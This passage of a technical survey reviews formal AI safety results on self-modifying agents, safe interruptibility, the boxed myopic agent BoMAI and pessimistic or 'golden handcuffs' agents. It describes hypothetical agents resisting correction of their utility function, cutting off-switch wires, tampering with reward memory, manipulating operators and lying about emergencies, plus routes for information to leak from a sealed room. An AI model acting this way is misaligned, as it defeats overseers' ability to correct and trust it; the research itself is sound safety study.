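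For example, suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step as it is, while the simpleton would earn 1 per step if the offer is real and 0 if it is a mistake. The agent accepts once it is more than 80% sure the offer is real. If it accepts, its builders lose a capable machine whether or not the offer is real.

Ring and Orseau explain in the companion paper that self-modification introduced mortality into the theory, because an agent could now change its code so that it no longer pursued its goal. In that paper, the environment can also overwrite the code, and they argue that an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code would stop exploring in some environments. If one action makes the environment delete the agent's code for a single step and then restore it, the agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, even if the action later becomes harmless.

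Ring and Orseau suggest that a mortal goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before faking its observations, since faking them can blind it to danger. It could reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Which it would choose depends on the environment, and Ring and Orseau don't prove that it would choose any of them.

### When an agent has no motive to change its goal

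Omohundro argued that a capable agent will protect its goal, because future versions of itself are more likely to achieve the goal if they still want to. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on.

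Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of its actions, and Everitt and colleagues define three ways:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
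- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions by its present policy whatever it does to its code.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

Suppose the agent scores 0.6 on average when it tries to win, and would score 0.1 if it stopped caring which moves it made.

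| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

After changing its utility function, the hedonistic agent may care only about surviving to enjoy the new one, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues left open when each would happen. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal but might do so by accident. They note that agents designed as if they were outside the world are typically ignorant in this sense. This fits AIXI, whose model leaves out its own hardware.

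The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by its *original* utility function. The theorem assumes that neither the percepts nor the utility depends directly on the agent's changes to itself.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent is still acting optimally and considers installing a new policy that would choose a worse action after some percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the current one. The agent therefore doesn't install it and is still acting optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

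A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. It could also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations that can't arise. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is more useful for safety because it covers *all* optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

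But Everitt and colleagues call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well, because their value is defined as the performance people are measuring. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to its code would do. And the theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened, since this doesn't change the utility function.

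The result does not hold for agents that only come close to the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, everything after the next 459 steps carries 1% of the total weight. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 might therefore install a policy that works well for 459 steps and then does nothing useful, or something terrible, forever.

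### A stable goal can be the wrong goal

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't depend on whether the original utility function is good. Suppose the designers of a recycling robot meant it to sort rubbish correctly, but wrote a utility function that counts every item it puts in any bin. The robot scores 0.9 by throwing things into bins at random. If the designers corrected the function, the robot would sort carefully and score only 0.6 by the original one. A realistic robot would therefore give up as much as 0.3 of its original score to prevent the correction, even if it understood what its designers had meant.

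Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist if people try to correct a mistaken utility function. They also warn that if the designers planned to update the utility function as the agent learned more about human values, the agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any exploration its designers added, because exploring usually lowers the expected score.

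Proving that an agent's goal is stable makes the agent safer only if the goal is right or gives the agent a reason to accept correction.

### Making interruptions invisible to learning

People may also want to stop a learning agent for a while without teaching it to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, fetching boxes then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting them. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider fetching boxes more important. A robot might learn to disable its off switch for the same reason.

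Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make an interruption a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Let π be the policy the agent has learned and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the one it must follow when interrupted, such as "stop moving". The agent then acts by

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

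$I(h)$ specifies when to interrupt, for instance after someone has pressed a red button. The number $\theta_t$ is how reliably the agent obeys.

They call π safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0 .$$

The history $h_{<t}$ includes all the interruptions so far, but both values are for a future without any more. The agent therefore eventually behaves in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. As with asymptotic optimality, a weaker version requires the gap to shrink only on average.

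Some common learning algorithms have this property in small worlds where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Q-learning estimates how good an action is by assuming that the best action will follow it, so a forced action doesn't distort the estimate. Sarsa instead uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

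### The universal agent and its exploration

AIXI was unsuitable for a similar theorem because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Orseau and Armstrong instead used an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. It occasionally explores with a burst of random actions about $\log t$ steps long.

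They proved that a slightly modified version of this agent is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in every deterministic computable environment. The modified agent is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruptions.

The proof requires the agent to explore a lot. If people always interrupt the agent in the same situation, it never learns what its other actions there would do, so the button must sometimes fail. The theorem sets the probability that a press works at step $t$ to $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, a press still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. The failure rate falls to 1% only after about $10^{43}$ steps. People can press again at the next step, but the agent may cause an accident before then.

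Orseau and Armstrong had to make the agent explore more often to get even this result. With the original rate of exploration, the button's probability of working would have had to be $1-1/\log(\log t)$, so it would fail about 38% of the time after a million steps. The modified agent starts about 1,000 bursts of random actions in its first million steps. An agent that explores like this in a world with traps is dangerous whether or not it resists the button, and its random actions could break the button.

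The theorem also covers only interruptions that the agent's own software carries out while percepts keep arriving. Cutting the agent's power is closer to death in Martin and colleagues' sense, and an agent that receives positive rewards and foresees the power cut has a reason to prevent it.

### Ignoring the button or wanting it to work

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible advanced agent lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward function for its task. If the function is wrong, an interruption pauses the agent, but it then resumes pursuing the same wrong goal.

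A safely interruptible agent has no motive to disable its button or to protect it. Suppose the warehouse robot could earn an extra 0.01 by selling scrap copper, and the easiest copper to get is in the wire to the red button. The robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button again, so it expects to lose nothing by cutting the wire. It might also build a second machine without a button.

Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to put down what it is carrying beforehand. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare. An agent that wanted people to be able to correct it would put down what it was carrying, report a loose wire, and tell people if it noticed that its reward function had left something out.

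## Can a universal agent be proved to have no use for power outside its task?

Omohundro argued that gaining power helps with almost any goal. An exception would be a goal that is achieved or missed before outside power could make a difference. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a universal agent with such a goal, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They proved, under assumptions discussed below, that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, and that it very probably ends up with no motive to influence the world outside its room.

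### A sealed room and a short horizon

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ steps. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode and gives BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

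BoMAI is "myopic" because in each episode it maximises only the reward of that episode. The argument for its safety is short:

1. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving.
2. The operator can't leave until the episode is over.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards of that episode.
4. So nothing BoMAI brings about outside can increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

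The argument requires both the room and the short horizon. An agent in the same room that cared about next week's rewards could gain by persuading the operator to do something for it outside. A myopic agent with internet access might do a lot of damage within one episode. The steeply discounting variant of AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered had the same problem as the myopic agent. BoMAI's episodes can last for hours because its safety depends on what can happen during an episode, not on the episode's length.

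The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research plan, need a person to judge the result. An automatic system could give the rewards for simple tasks, and the operator isn't meant as a safety measure.

### How the argument can fail

The four steps describe what is true of the room, but BoMAI acts on what it believes. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and someone could change them after the episode. At least two models therefore fit everything BoMAI has seen:

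- The reward is the number the operator enters.
- The reward is the number that a certain memory cell holds later, after the operator has left.

As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, these models make the same predictions, like the two hypotheses about the screen and the camera. The models' predictions differ for actions BoMAI hasn't tried, such as talking the operator, if it could, into sending a technician to overwrite the cell.

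| | Reward is what the operator enters | Reward is what the cell holds later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give an honest answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Get the cell overwritten with 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

An agent that believes the second model will try to get the cell overwritten. The real reward is only 0.2, but by the time the agent receives it, it has already tried to gain influence outside. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post that invited criticism of an early draft, Cohen wrote that he had taken months to notice this kind of model.

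### How BoMAI learns and plans

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model of its world and follows the policy that maximizes expected reward in that model before the episode ends. AIXI instead averages over all its models. Using one model simplifies a safety proof, which only has to show that this model is harmless, and prevents many improbable harmful models from adding up to a large influence.

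In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of this is

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}.$$

$\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain if the mentor takes over for episode $i$. As in Mentee's step-by-step version of this rule, η sets how readily BoMAI defers to the mentor. With η = 0.5 and an expected gain of 0.4, the mentor takes over with probability 20%.

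Like Mentee's, the theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that its hypotheses include the true environment μ and the mentor's real policy $\pi^h$. Its prior $w$ must also have finite entropy, which means that it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. The first theorem then limits exploration:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} .$$

In each episode BoMAI expects to learn at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, because it gains $\mathrm{IG}_i$ if the mentor takes over. Since $p_i$ is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, the expected learning is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total expected learning over all episodes can't exceed the initial uncertainty $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Dividing by the two weights turns this statement about BoMAI's expectations into one about the real world.

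The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, though BoMAI may never stop exploring completely. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to only 1.64, but the mentor would control about 14 of the first million episodes and would continue to take control occasionally forever. The bound is also too large to give a useful deadline. If the true environment and the mentor's policy together have a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the bound contains a factor of about $10^{301}$.

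The second main theorem is that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin above zero in only finitely many episodes. Cohen and colleagues call this "human-level intelligence". They expect BoMAI to do far better than people, because people don't learn everything they could from what they see. But they proved only the comparison with the mentor, which guarantees little if the mentor is bad at the task.

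### A prior that penalises memory

To make BoMAI prefer the harmless model to the one about the memory cell, Cohen and colleagues changed its prior. Each model is a program that works in two alternating phases. During an episode, it reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. The prior weight of a program is proportional to

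$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the program itself.

A harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and work out what happened there once the episode is over, when memory use isn't penalized. To output the reward, the harmful model has to predict during the episode what the operator will do after leaving and what the technician will do to the cell. If this takes 50 extra cells of memory, the harmful model's weight is multiplied by $2^{-50}$ with β = 1/2, and by $10^{-150}$ with β = 1/1000.

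The penalty applies only once, while evidence keeps accumulating, so a model that keeps predicting badly eventually loses, however little memory it uses. The penalty matters most when two models predict equally well, which is the problem with the memory cell.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the same researchers specified the prior completely. A program can store information in its internal states as well as in its memory cells, so the new version counts both. A program with $S$ states uses $\ell+\log_2 S$ units of space, so doubling the number of states costs as much as adding a cell. Its weight is proportional to

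$$\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of programs with $S$ states. They proved that this prior has finite entropy, which the 2019 paper had only required. They also used it to define a version of Kolmogorov complexity that measures how hard a string is to produce with little memory.

### What counts as a harmless model?

A model is just a program that outputs numbers, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for its rewards to "depend on the outside world". Cohen and colleagues define this by comparing the model with reality, in three steps:

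- A *feature* is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world, such as the number the operator enters. It must have a value at some point between any two consecutive actions.
- A program *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every step, its predicted reward has the same probability distribution as the feature would have in reality. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in the world.
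- A program is *benign* if it models at least one feature that is not affected by any outside events that the actions of the same episode have caused.

The last definition allows some outside influence. The operator may give low rewards after a bad journey to work, because BoMAI didn't cause the journey during this episode. The operator may also reward BoMAI for advice that worked well last week, because that advice belonged to an earlier episode.

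The definitions assume that "the state of the real world" is a well-defined mathematical object. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that making this precise would be an enormous project, but say they only need it to be possible in principle.

### The safety theorem

The theorem needs one more assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, there is some level of accuracy such that, with probability 1, after every episode, every non-benign model that predicts the whole future under BoMAI's policy to that accuracy needs more memory during episodes than the true model μ.

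The safety theorem is then

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big(\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big)=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI picks for episode $i$. In words, choose any failure probability δ above zero. If β is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is some episode after which every model BoMAI picks is benign.

The designer has to fix β before BoMAI starts, but the episode $i_0$ can differ from one run to another, and the theorem sets no limit on how late it comes. For a fixed β, there may also be a chance of up to δ that BoMAI keeps returning to harmful models forever.

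BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts accurately, by an earlier theorem of Hutter's, and with high probability it eventually uses no more memory than μ. By the assumption, an accurate harmful model would need more memory than μ. So once the chosen model is accurate and uses no more memory than μ, it can't be harmful.

The second fact comes from grouping together all the models that need more memory than μ. If μ starts out 1,000 times as probable as the whole group, the chance that the group overtakes μ infinitely many times is at most 1 in 1,000. A small enough β gives μ that advantage, because models lose prior probability for using extra memory.

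If μ's program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ before the memory penalty, this proof requires β to be about $2^{-1010}$ for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. One extra memory cell then lowers a program's weight as much as 1,010 extra bits of program would in an ordinary universal prior. The designer doesn't know μ's weight and so can't calculate the right β. A very small β also lowers μ's weight, which makes the bound on exploration even weaker. If μ needs 1,000 cells, the bound grows by a factor of roughly $2^{1{,}010{,}000}$.

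### A small test of the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning, as it stood in September 2019. For each task, they took the neural networks that performed above the median and picked the one with the narrowest widest layer. The width of that layer stood for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state stood for the size of the environment. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels. That gave ten tasks, including these:

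| Task | State variables | Width of widest layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally went with wider networks. But network widths could differ by a factor of four between two tasks of the same size, and programmers often choose a width out of habit, not because a narrower network would fail. These networks also choose actions and don't have to predict anything. The assumption compares a model of one room with a model of the same room plus events outside it, and the table includes no such comparison. Cohen and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and suggested tests in which one environment contains another.

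One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that the two kinds of model would differ so clearly. Operators think about what will happen after they leave, so an accurate model of an operator's mind may have to simulate some outside events anyway. Cohen answered that the operator won't imagine everything that matters outside, so simulating the real events still takes extra work. They were discussing the draft, which penalised computing time instead of memory, but the objection may be stronger for memory. A program can reuse the same memory for successive calculations, so a harmful model might fit a rough simulation of the outside world into memory it already needs for the room.

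### Before the limit

The safety theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes, and even one could be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason, which they describe as "hand-waving", to expect BoMAI to be safe much sooner. It will quickly learn, perhaps while the mentor is in control, that opening the door early brings no more reward. Because it never sees the outside world directly, it should learn this well before it can make elaborate plans involving that world.

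In the comments on the draft, Wei Dai described how the early episodes could go wrong. A fairly short program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that someone was using their universe's output as predictions, they could predict accurately for a long time so that BoMAI gave their model a high weight, then give false predictions to make BoMAI act in their interest. Each false prediction would reduce their model's weight, so they couldn't do this forever, but they might need to do it only once.

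Cohen doubted that such a model would win, because simulating a universe and its inhabitants is slow and planning a betrayal adds to the program's length. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that under the draft's prior, a program could avoid the penalty for slowness by doing its calculations in advance. Cohen then put the chance that such scheming models would dominate at about one in five, which he considered very high. The published version replaced that prior with the memory penalty, but its theorem still doesn't rule out such a model in the early episodes.

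Christiano also argued that a result about the limit doesn't need a special prior. Whenever BoMAI acts on a false belief about the memory cell, the prediction fails and the harmful model loses weight, so BoMAI can make this mistake only finitely often. Cohen replied that he wanted BoMAI to become safe without trying the dangerous action first. That is a good reason for the memory penalty, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that BoMAI never tries that action.

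Letting the mentor control a long series of episodes at the start would not completely solve the problem either. BoMAI would learn what happens when the mentor acts, but it can't check its predictions about its own policy until it follows that policy.

### Can the room keep information in?

If BoMAI could send a message out during an episode, someone outside might break in and change its rewards before the episode ended, and the safety argument would fail at its first step. Cohen and colleagues therefore sketched a room that they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole room. (They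 consider this less dangerous for the operator than working as a coal miner.)

They argue that, given some assumptions about physics, the room can limit the information that gets out during an episode to any desired amount. One assumption is that information travels only by matter, vibrations in matter, light or gravitational waves. They also considered neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

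A commenter objected that a superintelligent agent may understand physics better than its builders, and that "unknown unknowns" make any such box untrustworthy. Cohen thought it very unlikely that another way of sending information exists, and proposed switching BoMAI off or redesigning the room if anyone discovered one. This would help only if people found it before BoMAI used it.

The guarantee could also fail without a physical leak, because the theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that people keep using the room as intended. Another commenter expected strong pressure on the owners to remove the restrictions, because rival operators, such as Chinese and American ones, would compete for power and take more risks. Cohen replied that this pressure already exists for any dangerous AI and that BoMAI doesn't create it.

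### What happens when people act on its answers?

A benign model removes one motive, but it doesn't limit the effects of what BoMAI says. Suppose the operator gives BoMAI a high reward whenever it talks them into a grand plan. The persuasion and the reward both happen in the room, so a model that links them is benign. BoMAI then has a reason to persuade the operator, who may carry out the plan after leaving.

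For this reason, Dai had objected to calling the agent itself "benign", and Cohen changed the word in the title to "unambitious". Dai worried that a manipulated operator might leave with bad but extremely persuasive ideas and spread them. Cohen compared this to the fear that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it was right to ask, but that such a catastrophe would be a surprising accident, because BoMAI gains nothing from what the ideas do outside.

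Christiano objected that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person, which may not be good answers. In an example from the same discussion, someone describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, the operator will open the door and BoMAI will lose the rest of its rewards. With 90 steps left at an average reward of 0.7, it would lose 63 units, so it answers no. Giving a single reward for the whole episode would remove this incentive, but not the general incentive to please.

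Cohen and colleagues think people could fix such problems by trial and error, because a wrong answer isn't catastrophic if BoMAI has no ambitions in the outside world. A cancer researcher could test one of BoMAI's proposals, find that it fails, and be better able to judge the next one. Dai answered that each time people block one form of manipulation and try again, BoMAI gets another chance to find a form that does lasting harm. Trial and error therefore seems reasonable for mistaken research proposals, which people can test safely, but much less reasonable for manipulation that the operator doesn't notice.

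The 2021 paper adds two designs meant to produce answers that are correct, not just convincing. In the first, two agents in the room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides who wins. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither gains by trying to take over the outside world to settle the debate. Ideally, a clever opponent will expose false arguments, but both agents can still try to manipulate the operator.

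The second design has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is. BoMAI tries to make these forecasts accurate, as measured by a logarithmic score. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.69, so BoMAI does better by teaching the operator something true and relevant. It predicts which events will happen without considering its own actions as a possible cause, so it doesn't count making an event happen as a way to improve the score. Cohen and colleagues still put this agent in the sealed room, because an agent outside the room would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

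## Can an agent be proved to avoid catastrophes that nobody has defined?

BoMAI's guarantee depends on a sealed room, and it rules out only a motive to gain influence outside. An agent that works outside such a room can cause a disaster by accident, and its designers can't list every disaster in advance. Two designs deal with this by leaving anything unprecedented to a mentor, since no agent can learn by itself to avoid every trap. If the mentor never causes a certain catastrophe, the agent won't cause it either under the conditions below, even if nobody has defined it.

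### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst. It learns as AIXI does, but at each step it ranks the candidate environments by weight and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy with the best worst case in this set, $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$:

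$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose the agent can follow a familiar routine or try a new method. Three environments have 97% of the weight, and many unlikely ones share the rest.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Value of the routine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value of the new method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

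AIXI would try the new method because its average value is at least 0.78, while the routine's is at most 0.61. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 considers only A and B, so it tries the new method too. With β = 0.95 it must also consider C, where the new method is worth nothing, so it keeps to the routine.

An agent this cautious rarely explores, so it needs a mentor to show it better ways of acting. To decide whether to let the mentor act, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It then calculates $X$, the value of letting that modelled mentor act in that environment, and $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It lets the mentor act if $X>Y+Z$, where $Z$ is a random number. For example, if $Z$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, $X$ is 0.7 and $Y$ is 0.5, it lets the mentor act with probability 10%.

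The agent also hands over control whenever $Y=0$, that is, whenever every policy might earn it nothing. The safety proof depends on this rule. The real rewards must always stay above some fixed positive amount, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, although it considers one possible.

Cohen and Hutter proved the same kind of long-run results as for Mentee, under the same assumption about the agent's hypotheses. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the agent's current position, and it asks for help less and less often. The theorems don't bound how long this takes.

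### Leaving the first time to the mentor

An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all those in which the agent has just opened a valve while the tank was full. Nobody has to write $E$ down, but a program that recognises it must exist. If the agent considers every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits of time and memory, the program that recognises $E$ must run within slightly stricter limits.

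The theorem is that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor does, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and $c_E$ is the prior weight of an imaginary environment $\mu_E$ divided by $w(\mu)$. The environment $\mu_E$ behaves exactly like μ until $E$ happens, then gives zero reward forever. A program can simulate $\mu_E$ by simulating μ and checking for $E$ at every step, so $\mu_E$ is also on the agent's list.

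The proof has four steps:

1. Until $E$ happens, μ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions. Their weights therefore keep the ratio $c_E$, whatever the agent observes.
2. Misleading percepts can lower the weight of μ, but a large fall is unlikely. The chance that it ever falls to 1/1,000 of its starting value is at most 1 in 1,000, and likewise for any other factor. (This is Doob's inequality, which also limits how often a gambler can multiply a stake in a fair game.)
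3. The environments that the agent ignores have a total weight below 1 − β. If $\mu_E$ alone weighs more than that, the agent can't be ignoring it.
4. Any plan that starts by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a plan with a better worst case if there is one, and otherwise it calls the mentor.

The guarantee can fail only if the weight of μ falls too far. If the weight stays high enough, the agent is safe from every event whose $c_E$ is at least as large. A 1% limit on the probability of failure therefore applies to all these events together, not to each one separately.

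An event can also be "the agent takes an action the mentor would never take". The mentor never sets a precedent for this event, so if a program can recognise such actions within the limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably never takes them.

### The cost of so much pessimism

Suppose the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, recognising the catastrophe takes another 50 bits, so that $c_E=2^{-50}$, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. They then need

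$$1-\beta\le 0.01\times 2^{-150}\approx 7\times10^{-48}.$$

The agent can't ignore any environment whose weight is above this limit. That isn't a serious problem if the environment predicts badly, because its weight will fall. A weight that started near 1 and halved at every step would be below the limit after 157 steps. But the evidence never favours μ over $\mu_E$ while $E$ hasn't happened, so the agent keeps treating every simple enough event as dangerous, including harmless ones.

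Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a much higher weight on μ. The value of 1 − β could be about $4\times10^{-18}$ if that weight rose to 1/2. But training would not change $c_E$, because $c_E$ is the ratio of the weights of two environments that have predicted equally well. The designers also know neither $c_E$ nor $w(\mu)$, so they can't calculate the β they need.

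It is hard to say how useful such an agent would be. Cohen and Hutter suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit such patterns. This seems plausible, but it gives little reason to expect much from an agent that needs near-certainty to 47 decimal places.

They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage reward tampering. In the example with the screen and the camera, AIXI might hold up a sheet of paper to test which number determines its reward. A pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses about its reward seriously would judge this plan by the less favourable one, under which showing the camera a false number earns nothing extra. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and the argument works only while the agent still takes the less favourable hypothesis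 seriously.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from an agent that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where $L$ is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards close to 1, it is reluctant to try anything new, which could raise its reward only slightly but might, as far as it knows, bring −L.

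At each step, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent does the following:

- If the best policy it can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
- With probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer period, so that the agent can learn from it.
- Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.9 per step if nothing goes wrong, and $L$ is 1,000. Its expected value falls to −1 if it assigns a probability of about 0.19% to receiving −1,000 forever. With $L=2^{100}$, a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-30}$ is enough.

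### Measuring novelty by stopping complexity

This makes the agent safe only if the probability of −L rises when the agent is about to do something new. The universal prior raises it automatically. Ebtekar and Cohen describe when this happens using a measure called stopping complexity, which other researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018.

Imagine a program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at some point. The stopping complexity of a history $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that halts exactly at the end of $x$, without reading any further:

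$$K_{\text{stop}}(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(x,p)\text{ halts}\,\}.$$

A short program can halt the first time the temperature in a tank passes 200 degrees, so that moment has low stopping complexity and counts as novel. A program would need the exact step number or some other long description to halt at an ordinary moment.

The stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(x)$ is the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that halt exactly at $x$. Each program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to less than 1. Fewer than 1,024 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,024 or more, however long the agent runs.

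The safety theorem is that there is a constant $c$ such that a mentor chooses the action whenever

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})\ \ge\ \frac{c}{L+1}.$$

When the agent chooses for itself, its action never brings about a moment as novel as that.

To prove this, take any program that generates the history so far and any program that halts at the present moment. A combined program can run the generator until the other program halts, and give a reward of −L forever afterwards. Combining them takes a fixed number of bits, $b$. At a moment with stopping probability $M$, the agent therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-b}M$ to receiving −L from now on. Since no reward exceeds 1, its expected value is at most

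$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-b}M ,$$

which is −1 or less once $M$ reaches $2^{b+1}/(L+1)$.

The combined programs do the same job as $\mu_E$, but there is one for every way of generating the history, not just for the true environment. The proof doesn't involve μ, so unlike most theorems about universal agents, this safety result doesn't need realizability and doesn't get weaker as the real world gets more complicated.

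For an event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether $E$ has just happened. A corollary of the theorem is that, for some constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

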